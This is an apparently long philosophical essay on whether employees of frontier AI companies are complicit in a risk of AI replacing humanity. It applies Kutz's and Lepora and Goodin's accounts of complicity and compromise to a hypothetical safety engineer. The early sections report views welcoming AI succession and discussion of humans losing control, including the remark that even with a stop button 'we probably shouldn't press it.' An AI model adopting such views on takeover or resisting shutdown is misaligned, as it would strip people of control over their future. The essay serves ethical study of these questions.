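# Staying inside to moderate a dangerous AI project: compromise versus complicity

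## Who faces the choice to stay or leave, and under what kind of leader

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, are trying to build AI systems that outdo people at almost all intellectual work. Many who work in the field think the result could be catastrophic. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine-learning researcher put a 5 per cent chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when the question was about humans losing control of advanced systems (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend. In September 2026, while working there, he wrote that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10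 per cent.

People in his position have to decide whether to stay. Suppose an engineer at such a company tests new models before release. She thinks the company may be helping to end human control over the future, and that her tests make that outcome a little less likely. But the tests also let her employer tell customers that someone has checked the product. A person outside the company with a job offer faces much the same question. Officials of bad governments faced it long before language models existed, and philosophers have written about it under the headings of complicity, compromise, the lesser evil and dirty hands.

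Human replacement, or succession, means an outcome in which AI systems take over the future and humans die out or lose all say in it. A future in which eight billion people live comfortably but decide nothing would count. Staying to moderate means remaining in, or joining, an organization whose project one thinks is dangerous in order to make the result less bad, whether or not one succeeds. Mitigation means actually reducing the harm compared with what would have happened without the person. Turning a terrible product into a merely bad one is mitigation even though the bad product still ships, but winning a four-week delay is not if the release would have slipped by four weeks anyway.

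Enabling means making the harm more likely, faster or easier to defend, whatever the person intended. One person can reduce harm and enable it in the same week. If she finds a dangerous fault and her colleagues repair it, she has helped reduce the harm, but the repair also removes the best reason to delay the release.

What an insider can achieve depends partly on who leads the project. Some leaders think replacing humans with AI would be good, some would accept it as a tradeoff, and some dread it but keep racing because they believe their rivals would be worse. People often conflate these views in public debate, though the evidence for each differs in quality.

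### Leaders who think replacement would be good

The clearest advocate of succession is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who pioneered reinforcement learning (training a system by trial, error and reward). He received the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, in March 2025. In an interview that year with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called succession inevitable and gave four reasons: no government or organization gives humanity a single point of view about how to run the world, researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power.

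Someone could accept all these steps as a forecast and still be horrified by it. Sutton approves because he sees the passage from beings that replicate to beings that are designed as one of the great stages of the universe, alongside the formation of stars, planets and life, and he thinks people should be proud of starting it. Patel objected that kinship settles little, since Nazis were human too and nobody would be content to hand them the future. Sutton answered that most people have never had much influence over events, and that he thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad". He also granted that some forms of succession would be worse than others, and said that change should be voluntary. That condition is hard to reconcile with his forecast, because people have little to consent to if succession will happen whatever they want. He also uses the term more broadly than the definition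 above, counting a future run by technologically augmented humans as succession.

Sutton has said such things for a decade, with varying bluntness. He asked in a 2015 talk whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life, and said in July 2023 that "we should not resist succession", according to *Can Humanity Survive AI*, pelayoarbues's reading notes on a magazine article. At the University of Toronto he argued that holding powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical (Schwartz Reisman Institute, *What is the future of AI alignment?*). In the abstract of another talk, in *The future of AI*, he says more gently that people should embrace AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He used the same words in his Edmonton keynote (BetaKit, *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*). He repeated the four steps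 in Shanghai in September 2025 (Shanghai Municipal Government, *AI fear exaggerated*, 2025).

Sutton's starkest recent remarks appear in an October 2025 *Wall Street Journal* essay on people its author called the "Cheerful Apocalyptics". Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes the essay at length. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton replied that he saw nothing sacred in human DNA, and that if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK". That condition is an important part of his answer, and hostile retellings tend to omit it.

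Sutton is a professor at the University of Alberta and chief scientific adviser to the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, and he does not run a leading AI company. Faggella's *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place* also lists him as a research scientist at Keen Technologies, a small AI firm.

Larry Page co-founded Google and was chief executive of its parent company, Alphabet, until 2019. On 28 April 2026, Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that he and Page had argued about AI in 2015. Musk said that Page predicted a utopia and, when Musk worried about the risks, called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. He told the jury that this remark was "the reason OpenAI exists" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*).

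Accounts differ on the date. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, as summarized by Fortune (2023), places an argument between Musk and Page over whether AI could replace humans at a birthday party in 2013, before Google bought the AI company DeepMind. The *New York Times* version, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'*, places the insult at Musk's 44th birthday in 2015, in front of other guests at a Napa Valley resort. The *Journal* essay gives 2017, but that is when the physicist Max Tegmark published *Life 3.0*, the essay's source for the story. The friends may well have quarrelled more than once. The date 2015 has better support for the word "specieist" itself, since Musk's sworn testimony and the *Times* account agree on it.

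Musk also had an interest in how the story sounded. He was seeking more than $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft, and a founding story in which he rescued humanity from Google helped his case. OpenAI's lawyer told the same jury that the suit came from "sour grapes". Tegmark's book is therefore useful as a second account. In it, Page argues passionately that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and that restraining digital minds would be wrong. Page has not made this case in public himself. It is fairly well attested that he held this opinion privately about a decade ago, but there is no sign that Google ever made it policy.

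It is hard to say how common the view is among less famous people. The virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, who works at Microsoft, told the *Journal*'s essayist that few people hold it but that those who do occupy "stations of great influence". According to Tech Policy Press, he also told Vox that he meets many AI workers who think it would be good to wipe people out. Tech Policy Press also describes a symposium titled "Worthy Successor" that the market researcher Daniel Faggella held in a San Francisco mansion. Lanier named nobody, and the account of who attended is Faggella's own. A claim that 10 per cent of AI researchers might welcome extinction circulated on Reddit in 2025, but nobody cited a survey to support it.

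The case of Michael Druggan, an engineer xAI dismissed in 2025, prompted that claim. He announced that the company had let him go over posts about his "stance on AI philosophy". TechIssuesToday reports that when another user wrote that he would prefer his child to live, Druggan answered "Selfish tbh". It also reports that he imagined a future AI that might matter morally 10^100 times as much as one person, and concluded that standing in its way would be extremely selfish, whatever the danger to him and those closest to him. He later denied being anti-human or wanting extinction, and maintained that superintelligence was "worth the risk". His argument depends on the enormous moral weight he assigns to the AI, so anyone who doubts that moral significance adds up in that way, or that an AI would have any, has no reason to accept it. Druggan held no position of command, but his case shows that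 a believer in succession can do technical work at a leading company, and that the company preferred to be rid of him once the belief became a public embarrassment.

### Leaders who would accept it as a price

Musk himself is an example, and he runs a leading AI company. Launching xAI's chatbot Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity. He added that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it would be bad, because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen" (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*).

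A year later Musk went further. In an interview with *The Economist* on 23 July 2026 (transcribed as *Elon Musk on AI*, 2026), he said humans were unlikely to still be in control in ten years, and compared them to chimpanzees trying to stay in charge of people. He saw no way to stop the momentum of AI and robots. He said he sometimes thought that even with a stop button "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely outcome was abundance for all. When the interviewer reminded him of his old estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that killer robots would wipe out humanity, he replied that the risk was "not zero". She pressed him on the number, and he talked about the heat death of the universe.

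Musk gives two reasons there, and an employee would need a different answer to each. Evidence that abundance is less likely than he thinks might persuade a leader who is counting on it, but even good evidence would give a leader little reason to delay work at his own firm if he thinks the whole process can't be stopped.

Musk says he wants AI to preserve humanity, not replace it. He told Patel in February 2026 that xAI's mission is to understand the universe, and that an AI faithful to this mission would keep humanity and help it expand, because people are more interesting than rocks and eliminating them would yield only a tiny number of extra robots. Patel doubted that humans are the most interesting thing one could make out of the same atoms. Musk conceded that these were "only probabilities", and he did not expect humans to control something vastly more intelligent than they are. The future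 he hopes for keeps people alive, but it is less clear whether they would have any say in it. He compared their position to that of chimpanzees, for whom humans have set up protected zones without consulting them.

### Leaders who dread it and race on

In the *Economist* interview, Musk said he founded OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which then had something close to a monopoly on AI. Anthropic later spun out of OpenAI, and he said the combined effect was to speed AI up, "which wasn't really my intention". As he saw it, one could then be sad about it or join in. An employee who signed on with a frightened founder in 2015 could, ten years later, have been working in a field that he had helped to accelerate and no longer wanted to stop.

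Anthropic is the company that observers most often describe as racing out of fear. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech given at a Berkeley conference in October 2025, co-founder Jack Clark compared people now to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom and fears that they are creatures. The fullest account of the racing comes from below the company's leadership. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described its staff as understanding the risks well but "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would act as responsibly. Coxon was explaining why he had left, which may be a reason to discount his account, but Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team there, gave a similar one in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, that more senior employees are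 more worried, and that companies build it anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

Marks cited commercial pressure alongside fear. Nolan notes that Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, which is a reason to take that pressure seriously. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is racing because it fears worse rivals or because it wants the money, since it would release the next model either way. An insider may be able to tell by watching what the leaders do when caution means losing a sale.

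No leading AI company has adopted human replacement as an aim. OpenAI began as a nonprofit "for the benefit of all mankind", and xAI aims to understand the universe. The outspoken advocate of replacement holds academic and research posts, and the former chief executive who apparently agreed with him never said so publicly. But a company can bring about an outcome it does not aim for. Musk and Marks, who agree on little else, both describe an industry that keeps going despite a risk its own people acknowledge.

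### What an employee can do

A worried employee has about six options, some of which can be combined. She can continue with capability work, which makes the systems more powerful, and keep her doubts to herself. She can move to safety work, testing models for dangerous behaviour or looking for ways to make them reliable. Marks, whose own team does such work, describes its results so far in modest terms, as "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

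Open opposition means objecting while still employed. Hubinger and Marks did so in public when they endorsed parts of Coxon's warning, and more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Employees who object in large numbers or hold senior positions have some protection. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, says that he complained repeatedly to his supervisors about safety and that the company fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was to present his concerns to its leadership. These allegations come from a lawsuit reported in Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) and have not yet been tested in court.

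A resignation can be quiet or public, depending on what the person says about the employer. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, announced in August 2025 that he was leaving to work on AI that is "safe and beneficial to humanity". He accused nobody, and Musk thanked him (SiliconANGLE, *Igor Babuschkin, co-founder of Elon Musk’s xAI, is leaving the company*, 2025). Unlike Coxon, who left with an accusation, Babuschkin told outsiders very little about what he had seen.

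The remaining option is for an outsider to take a safety job on the project in order to moderate it. She has the same aim as an insider who stays, but she starts with no allies and no record of having won any changes, and she adds labor that the project didn't already have.

### An invented engineer

Real cases are complicated, so an invented one is useful here. A safety engineer works at a leading AI company. Her chief executive says in interviews that it would be good for AI to succeed humanity. He has never told the staff to bring this about, and the company's published mission does not mention it. Her team tests each new model before release and reports the results. When the results are bad and she presses hard, she can sometimes get the release delayed by a few weeks or persuade the company to let outside reviewers examine the model first. Other times the chief executive listens to her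 and releases the model on schedule.

Her work also helps the releases go ahead. She finds faults, her colleagues repair them, and the repaired model sells better and worries regulators less. The sales staff quote her reports. When journalists ask about the chief executive's opinions, the press office truthfully answers that the company has a serious safety team.

No head of a leading AI company is on record as talking like her chief executive. The example combines Sutton's opinion with Musk's job. She can't assume that she and her chief executive disagree only about means, as she could under a leader who shared her fear. She has an offer from a research institute outside the industry but hasn't answered it yet.

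## Complicity: what makes an employee share in a wrong

The safety engineer with the unanswered job offer will not decide whether AI replaces humanity. If it is wrong for her to stay, it is because she helps someone else do wrong. Philosophers call this complicity, meaning moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong committed mainly by someone else.

An employee can be complicit only if the company is doing something wrong. The most likely wrong here is that the company knowingly exposes everyone to a serious chance of replacement without their agreement. Someone who thinks that chance is negligible, or that the existence of worse rivals excuses the race, will see no wrong to share in. The engineer rejects both views, so she has to work out how much of the wrong is hers.

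### Kutz: taking part is enough

The philosopher Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that, contrary to what most people assume, a person can be accountable for a harm without having made a difference to it or had any control over it. Large groups cause many of the worst harms, and hardly any member of a large group makes a difference alone. If accountability required making a difference and having control, thousands of people could take part in a great wrong and none of them would be accountable for it.

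One of Kutz's cases is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a blog post about a talk he gave, 1,000 aircraft and 8,000 crewmen took part, and just as many people would have died if 999 aircraft had flown. Each airman could truthfully say that he had made no difference, yet most of us would think badly of an airman who said so and gave it no more thought.

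Kutz's Complicity Principle closes this gap by making a person accountable for what others do whenever she intentionally participates in the wrong they do or the harm they cause. She is accountable for what they do together, "independently of the actual difference I make". Participating, in his sense, means acting with an intention aimed at a collective end. If two friends are going on a picnic and one buys the wine while the other buys the cheese, neither could explain the shopping without mentioning the picnic.

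Two of Kutz's examples, which Pauer-Studer discusses in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018), are about employees. An engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. Kutz holds him complicit because he keeps working with the company, even if he is sceptical of its ends. Miriam, who leans towards pacifism, does research in a university laboratory that the US Defense Department funds. She says "I only work in the lab". Kutz replies that her work there makes sense only as part of the larger project.

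The safety engineer makes the same kind of claim when she says "I only run the tests." The company tests its models in order to release them, and she could not explain her job without mentioning the releases. On Kutz's principle she is accountable for them and for the danger they pose, however many delays she has won. The principle does not make her accountable in the same way for her chief executive's hopes of replacing humanity, because she can explain her job without mentioning them.

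Kutz says that Miriam can't keep up her excuse psychologically, but Pauer-Studer objects that some people are so good at deceiving themselves that they may keep up such an excuse for an entire career. She would ask instead whether an employee's description of her job is coherent given the organization's rules and aims, whatever the employee believes. That test is more useful for the safety engineer, who can coherently call herself a brake on the project only if the company's procedures sometimes let a bad result stop a release.

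### Lepora and Goodin: contributing and knowing

Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, once gave a medical talk in a poor country at war. Afterwards, a young soldier asked her whether he should use condoms when he raped people. She said yes. According to a review in *Ethics & International Affairs*, the question of whether her answer had made her complicit in his later rapes prompted *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), which she wrote with the philosopher Robert Goodin.

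Lepora and Goodin think that Kutz conflates joining a project with contributing to it. In their example, a householder who gives a Boy Scout money for his troop's project contributes to the project without joining the troop. They count a person as complicit if she voluntarily contributes to a wrong and knows, or should know, both that she is helping and that what she is helping is wrong. An outside consultant who tests models for the company could therefore be complicit, even though she never joined it.

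Anyone who meets this minimum has "a case to answer", but she may have a good answer. In *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, Mellema (2016) takes the stricter view that the act that makes someone an accomplice is always blameworthy.

Others would call a helper complicit only if she wants the wrong to succeed. As Bazargan-Forward (2017) notes in *Complicity*, the American judge Learned Hand took this view of criminal accomplices in 1938, while other lawyers think that knowledge is enough. By Hand's standard, the safety engineer is not an accomplice. Lepora and Goodin reply with the example of a man who signs a cheque knowing that the recipient will spend the money on weapons and kill people with them. He may hate the killing, but he still intends to sign the cheque.

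In his *Response to 'On Complicity and Compromise' by Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin* in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, the humanitarian ethicist Philippe Calain called leaving shared purpose out of the definition of complicity perhaps controversial but "in any case" convincing. He seems right on both counts. If complicity required shared purpose, an employee could clear herself by disliking the project while she went on building it. But the knowledge standard covers a great many people, even a cook in the company canteen who knows about the project from the news. A yes-or-no verdict on all of them would be nearly useless, so Lepora and Goodin grade complicity by degree.

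They also distinguish complicity from related concepts. Two executives who secretly agree to bury an alarming test result are colluding, which is more than complicity because they carry out the wrong themselves. A manager who notices and looks the other way is conniving. A director who learns of it a year later and forgives them is condoning it, and an investor who keeps dining with them is consorting with wrongdoers. The manager, director and investor are not complicit if they had no effect on what happened, though they may be open to criticism on other grounds. They become complicit if their behaviour contributes to a later wrong, for instance by making the executives confident that nobody will intervene.

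The safety engineer's position is closest to what Lepora and Goodin call collaboration. Brock (2016) explains in *Consumer Complicity and Labor Exploitation* that a collaborator accepts someone else's plan as a basis for her actions but need not adopt it as her own. The engineer did not set the release schedule and might wish it were slower, but she fits her tests to it.

### The formula

Lepora and Goodin make the blame for an act of complicity a function of the badness of the main wrong, the helper's responsibility for her contribution, the size of that contribution and the extent to which she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, gives the function in symbols:

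CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB stands for complicit blameworthiness, RF for responsibility, BF for badness, CF for contribution and SP for shared purpose. The blame is *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts against the act but leaves open whether the act was right overall.

How bad a wrong is and how much blame a person deserves for committing it are separate questions. In one of Lepora and Goodin's examples, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman, and Jim shoots her. Jim has done the worse thing, but Sam deserves more of the blame because Jim acted under duress.

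Responsibility depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily, knew she was contributing and knew that what she contributed to was wrong. If any of these is missing, responsibility (RF) is zero and so is the blame, because RF multiplies both halves of the formula. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but bears no blame. Ignorance excuses people only if they could not have known better or had no duty to find out, so it does not excuse an AI employee who deliberately avoids reading the test reports.

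Contribution has the most parts, and the main one is centrality. Lepora and Goodin define it as the share of the ways the wrong could come about, weighted by probability, in which the helper's act is necessary. Suppose the company could get a dangerous model onto the market by selling it to a customer who demands a safety report (probability 0.2), releasing it with no report (0.5) or licensing it to a government (0.3). If the engineer's report is necessary only for the first route, its centrality is 0.2.

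Contribution also rises if the act comes late in the chain of causes, if nobody can undo it, and if the helper took part in making the plan. Lepora and Goodin compare a scientist who helps to plan a nuclear bomb with one who does technical work on it to someone else's specification, purely for the pay. Both are complicit, but their roles differ greatly. The last two factors are when the act occurs relative to the wrong and how readily the helper adjusts to what the wrongdoers do.

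They base all these judgments on what people could foresee when they made the decision. An engineer who helped a company gamble with everyone's future was complicit even if the gamble succeeds, and nobody should blame her for consequences that no one could have expected at the time.

The first half of the formula leaves out shared purpose, so blame can be above zero even when SP is zero. The man who signs the cheque knows what the money will buy and contributes to something terrible, so RF, BF and CF are all positive. Wanting the killing would add to his blame through the second half. A small contribution can also carry a lot of blame if the wrong is bad enough. Brock quotes their example of a postman who simply delivered the mail for the Nazis. His contribution to the Holocaust was tiny, but the formula multiplies it by the badness of the Holocaust, so the result might be quite high.

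### Four employees

The scores below are invented and only show how the formula works. Responsibility and contribution run from 0 to 1, badness from 0 to 100 and shared purpose from 0 to 50. In the first case, the chief executive doesn't want humans replaced but knowingly runs that risk to get to powerful AI first, which scores 50 for badness.

The safety engineer reads every test result and has another job on offer, so her responsibility is 1.0. Her contribution is 0.2, as calculated above, and she shares none of the recklessness. A capability researcher, whose job is to make the models more powerful, gets 0.9 for responsibility. His contribution is 0.6, since he helps choose which methods the company tries and nobody can unlearn a method that works. He also wants to win the race and doesn't worry much about the danger, so he gets 10 for shared purpose.

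A security engineer keeps thieves from copying the company's models. The project could not go on for long without this protection, but his work is far from any decision to release, and he sees access logs, not test results. He gets 0.7 for responsibility and 0.2 for contribution. The company's spokesperson reassures journalists and legislators. She gets 0.8 for responsibility, 0.2 for contribution, and 5 for shared purpose because she wants her side to win.

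| Employee | Leader runs the risk (badness 50) | Leader wants replacement (badness 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety engineer | 1.0 × 50 × 0.2 + 1.0 × 0 = 10 | 1.0 × 80 × 0.2 + 1.0 × 0 = 16 |
| Capability researcher | 0.9 × 50 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 36 | 0.9 × 80 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 52.2 |
| Security engineer | 0.7 × 50 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0 = 7 | 0.7 × 80 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0 = 11.2 |
| Spokesperson | 0.8 × 50 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 5 = 12 | 1.0 × 80 × 0.3 + 1.0 × 5 = 29 |

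Under Kutz's principle, all four are accountable. As Luban points out in *Complicity and Lesser Evils* (2021), Kutz mostly asks whether a participant is culpable, while Lepora and Goodin ask how culpable she is. Kutz does accept that participants who knew less, or who wished that parts of the project would fail, may warrant a different response.

### When the chief executive wants replacement

The right-hand column of the table has the chief executive from the original example, who thinks AI ought to succeed humanity. The rise in badness from 50 to 80 is open to dispute. Lepora and Goodin score the wrong and not the wrongdoer's character, so a leader's private wish should not count by itself. If the company would do the same things under a leader who feared that AI would replace humanity, badness could stay at 50 and the safety engineer's score at 10. But the company would probably act differently,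 because a leader who dreads replacement may stop when the evidence gets bad enough, and one who welcomes it has less reason to. Many people also think that pursuing a harm is a worse wrong than risking it.

The spokesperson's score changes the most, from 12 to 29. Journalists now ask her whether her boss wants humans to die out, so she can't plead ignorance, and her responsibility rises to 1.0. Her contribution rises to 0.3 because hiding or softening the aim now helps keep the project going. When she truthfully answers that the company has a serious safety team, she is using the safety engineer's work to hide or soften that aim.

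The capability researcher's score depends a lot on his own opinions. The table assumes that he only wants to win. If he came to agree with the chief executive and worked harder for that reason, his shared purpose might be 40, and his total would rise to 0.9 × 80 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 40 = 79.2. An engineer with the opinions of Michael Druggan, whom xAI dismissed, might have a similar score without any power to command.

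The safety engineer shares no purpose with either kind of leader, so the second half of her formula stays at zero, but her contribution may not stay at 0.2. Under a leader who is afraid, an alarming result from her team might stop a model for good. Under a leader who welcomes succession, the same result is more likely to lead to a list of repairs, after which the model goes on sale. If that raised her contribution to 0.3, her score would be 24 instead of 16. Though she did the same job equally well, she would bear more than twice the blame she had under the first leader.

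### Whether anyone can use the numbers

An obvious objection is that nobody can measure these things or tell a contribution of 0.2 from one of 0.3, yet that difference can change the ranking. In the left-hand column, the spokesperson scores slightly worse than the safety engineer. If the engineer's contribution were raised to 0.3, her score would be 15, worse than the spokesperson's.

The way the formula combines the factors is also a problem. It multiplies contribution by badness but adds shared purpose separately. Suppose the wrong in the left-hand column has a badness of 1,000 instead of the table's 50. The safety engineer then scores 200 and the spokesperson 164, of which only 4 points come from shared purpose. The worse the wrong is, the less it matters in this formula whether the helper wanted it, which can't be right. Scorers could give shared purpose more points when the purpose is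 worse, but then they would be putting in by hand what the formula was meant to work out.

Some of the ranking still holds. The capability researcher scores worst in both columns, and he still does in the left-hand one if his contribution is halved, with 22.5 against the spokesperson's 12. So the formula can support a rough claim, such as that building more powerful models involves a person more deeply than guarding them, but it can't settle close comparisons. The publisher describes it as a "decision heuristic". The *Ethics & International Affairs* reviewer found the framework "a bit clunky" but thought it would help people think through their predicament. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, an article on the fertility industry, uses the factors as a list of questions. This seems the best way to use them, because an employee learns more by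 asking herself whether she helped to make the plan than by scoring her answer.

Very small contributions raise a harder problem. Bazargan-Forward describes a villain who collects money to hire an assassin and receives small sums from hundreds of criminals, far more than he needs, so no single donation makes any difference to the murder. Katz, writing in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, objects that by defining complicity as a causal contribution, Lepora and Goodin bring back the problem Kutz set out to solve. Lepora and Goodin's answer is that an act can be potentially essential, as when each member of a firing squad is complicit because the other rifles might have jammed. This works for a squad of four, but with hundreds of surplus donors the chance that any one of them matters is close to zero, and so is the contribution factor, so Kutz's account fits the donors better. For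 a company with thousands of staff, it makes sense to use his principle to decide who is involved at all, and Lepora and Goodin's factors to compare the people who are.

### Good and bad contributions

The safety engineer could object that the formula subtracts nothing for her work finding dangerous faults and getting them repaired.

Luban examines the case of Bernhard Lösener, a lawyer in Hitler's Interior Ministry who helped draft the Nuremberg Laws and fought to narrow them. Luban concludes that Lösener contributed to the persecution by drafting the laws and reduced it by narrowing them, and that these effects "don't cancel each other out". Lepora and Goodin agree. They compare a choice that does 4 units of good and 2 of harm with one that does 1,002 units of good and 1,000 of harm. Both have a net good of 2, but they argue that anyone who sees no difference between them has missed something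 of great moral importance.

So a high score on the formula is not by itself a reason to resign. Brock points out that a full judgment must also consider the alternatives, which the formula leaves out. Oskar Schindler made armaments for the Nazi regime and employed more than 1,200 Jews whom it would otherwise have deported. He was complicit, but Lepora and Goodin think he was right. The safety engineer can't take 10 points off her score for every fault she repairs, but she can acknowledge that she contributes to the project and then ask whether the faults she catches justify her contribution.

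Luban would also weigh the person's character, which Lepora and Goodin leave out. Two engineers with identical scores may differ in whether they still think hard about what their work is for.

### The doctor in the torture room

Lepora and Goodin apply their account to a doctor whom torturers allow to treat their victim. Treating the victim may help the torture continue, but refusing abandons him. In *The Tortured Patient*, Lepora and Millum argue that complicity is sometimes the right choice overall. Lepora and Goodin add that the doctor should respect the patient's wishes about treatment.

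The philosopher Henry Shue accepts the general claim that a person can permissibly be complicit in a wrong if she doesn't share its purpose and can reasonably expect to lessen it. In *Complicity and torture* (2017) he doubts that this claim covers the psychological torture that the CIA developed. This torture is meant to reduce victims to a compliant, childlike state, so a doctor can't treat the wishes they express as truly their own. Interrogators also have a reason to keep a victim from getting to know any one doctor, because they are trying to disorient him. They control the place so completely that a doctor can do only what the torture requires.

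In their reply, *On complicity and compromise* (2016), Lepora and Goodin argue that a doctor who refuses a torture victim's request for treatment because he is no longer competent to make it leaves him with no support. They add that she may even repeat the torturers' message that he is a child, in which case her refusal would itself be a form of complicity.

This is a good answer about the victim's consent, but it is hard to apply to an AI company. The tortured man asks the doctor for help, whereas nobody whom AI might replace has asked the safety engineer to stay. She has to guess what they would want, and some of them would surely prefer that she leave and tell them what she knows.

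Shue's point about control does apply to the engineer. The argument for being complicit depends on the helper being able to lessen the wrong, which requires some freedom to defy the people in charge. The engineer has a little of this freedom, since she can sometimes get a release delayed or bring in outside reviewers. If the chief executive began to choose which tests her team ran and who saw the results, then by Shue's reasoning she would lose her justification for being there, even though her salary, her title and perhaps her daily routine would stay the same.

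## Compromise, and whether human replacement can be bargained over

The safety engineer may say that she has made a compromise and is not an accomplice. She puts up with a project she fears, and in return, on her account, the company lets her slow it down and make it safer. People usually say this in their own defence, because "compromise" suggests give and take between reasonable people. How good a defence it is depends on what a compromise commits her to and whether she has actually made one.

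### Agreeing a plan and carrying it out

In Lepora and Goodin's account, the parties to a compromise first agree on a plan, and then each does her share of it. Because they make the plan together, each is a co-principal, fully responsible for it, as a business partner is for the firm's debts. Each also contributes to whatever the other does under the plan, including acts she herself thinks are wrong.

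Lepora and Goodin distinguish three kinds of compromise. In a substitution compromise, the parties settle on something neither had proposed. For example, two doctors who disagree on principle about whether to tell a dying man his diagnosis might agree to tell his family. In an intersection compromise, the parties act only on what they already agree about. If one doctor wants to treat the neediest patients first and another wants to treat those who would benefit most, they can start with the patients on both lists. In a conjunction compromise, the parties' principles flatly contradict each other, and each side gets some of what it wants. This is the most troubling kind, because each party helps the other do things that she herself thinks are wrong.

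Suppose the safety engineer offers to sign the report on a new model if outside reviewers get two months with the next one, and the chief executive agrees. This is a conjunction compromise, in which he gets a release that she thinks reckless and she gets reviewers whom he thinks a nuisance. Lepora and Goodin argue that a compromise multiplies responsibility rather than dividing it between the two parties. She remains responsible for her signature and becomes partly responsible for the release it makes possible. As a co-principal, she is also more deeply involved than the helpers to whom the formula for complicity applies. So an insider who bargains may win more than a colleague who just runs the tests, but she also bears more responsibility.

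### The doctor who said yes

Lepora's answer to the soldier who asked about condoms was a different kind of case. She was certain that he should not rape anyone, and nearly as certain that he should always use condoms. As Lepora and Goodin tell it, she assumed that a rape is less bad for the woman if it does not also leave her with an infection or an unwanted pregnancy. She wondered whether she should have lied about how well condoms work, in the hope of deterring him, or refused to answer.

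The soldier promised her nothing, and she did not agree to his raping anyone, so she made no compromise with him. But Lepora and Goodin think the more basic form of compromise takes place within one person, who has to give up something she cares about on principle for something she cares about more. This is why nobody feels compromised after haggling over a used car, where only money is at stake. Räikkä (2024) notes in *Intra-Personal Compromises* that philosophers have paid this inner form little attention.

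Much of the safety engineer's ordinary work resembles the doctor's answer, because she tells people how to do more safely something she thinks they should not do. The doctor's advice spared a woman harm only if the soldier would have raped her anyway. If fear of disease had been holding him back, the same advice would have removed a restraint. The engineer's advice could also remove a restraint, but she is more likely than the doctor to find out whether it does, because she can see whether the company goes ahead with releases that her team has not made safer.

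### Bad deals and rotten ones

Some agreements are wrong whatever they gain. In *I. Indecent Compromise II. Decent Peace*, the philosopher Avishai Margalit (2006) calls these rotten compromises. For Margalit, a compromise in the full sense breaks a deadlock through concessions on both sides, without coercion, and expresses some recognition of the other's point of view. The parties also have to trust each other's promises. He calls a compromise rotten if it sets up or upholds an inhuman regime, one that combines cruelty (a pattern of behaviour that wilfully causes pain and distress) with humiliation (treating humans as nonhumans).

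Margalit wants the category of rotten compromises to be small. In his 2010 book, published in German as *Über Kompromisse* (Margalit, 2011), he lists several kinds of deals that are morally objectionable without being rotten. Shady deals have dubious motives, bad ones exchange beads and buttons for things of real value, and shabby ones exploit the other side's weakness. Any of these might be justified if the alternatives were worse. His example of a rotten deal is the set of 1884 and 1885 treaties in which France and the United States recognized King Leopold II's rule over the Congo in return for trading advantages. Leopold's regime enslaved the population, about half of whom died.

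The Munich agreement of 1938 was rotten for another reason, according to Margalit. Britain and France made it with Hitler, who denied that all humans belong to one moral community. The agreement let him take the Sudetenland, the German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. Margalit thinks a democratic German government could have made a respectable case for the same territory.

Margalit's line is less absolute than it sounds. In the lectures he says that people should accept a rotten compromise if, and only if, it prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation. In the book he is stricter, saying that such a compromise is never justified and can at best be excused. He also says little that would condemn people who bargain under threat. When an audience member asked about deals with inhuman regimes that have nuclear weapons, Margalit (2009), in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, replied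 that it depends on whether the situation is coercive, and that he had no recipe for coercive cases.

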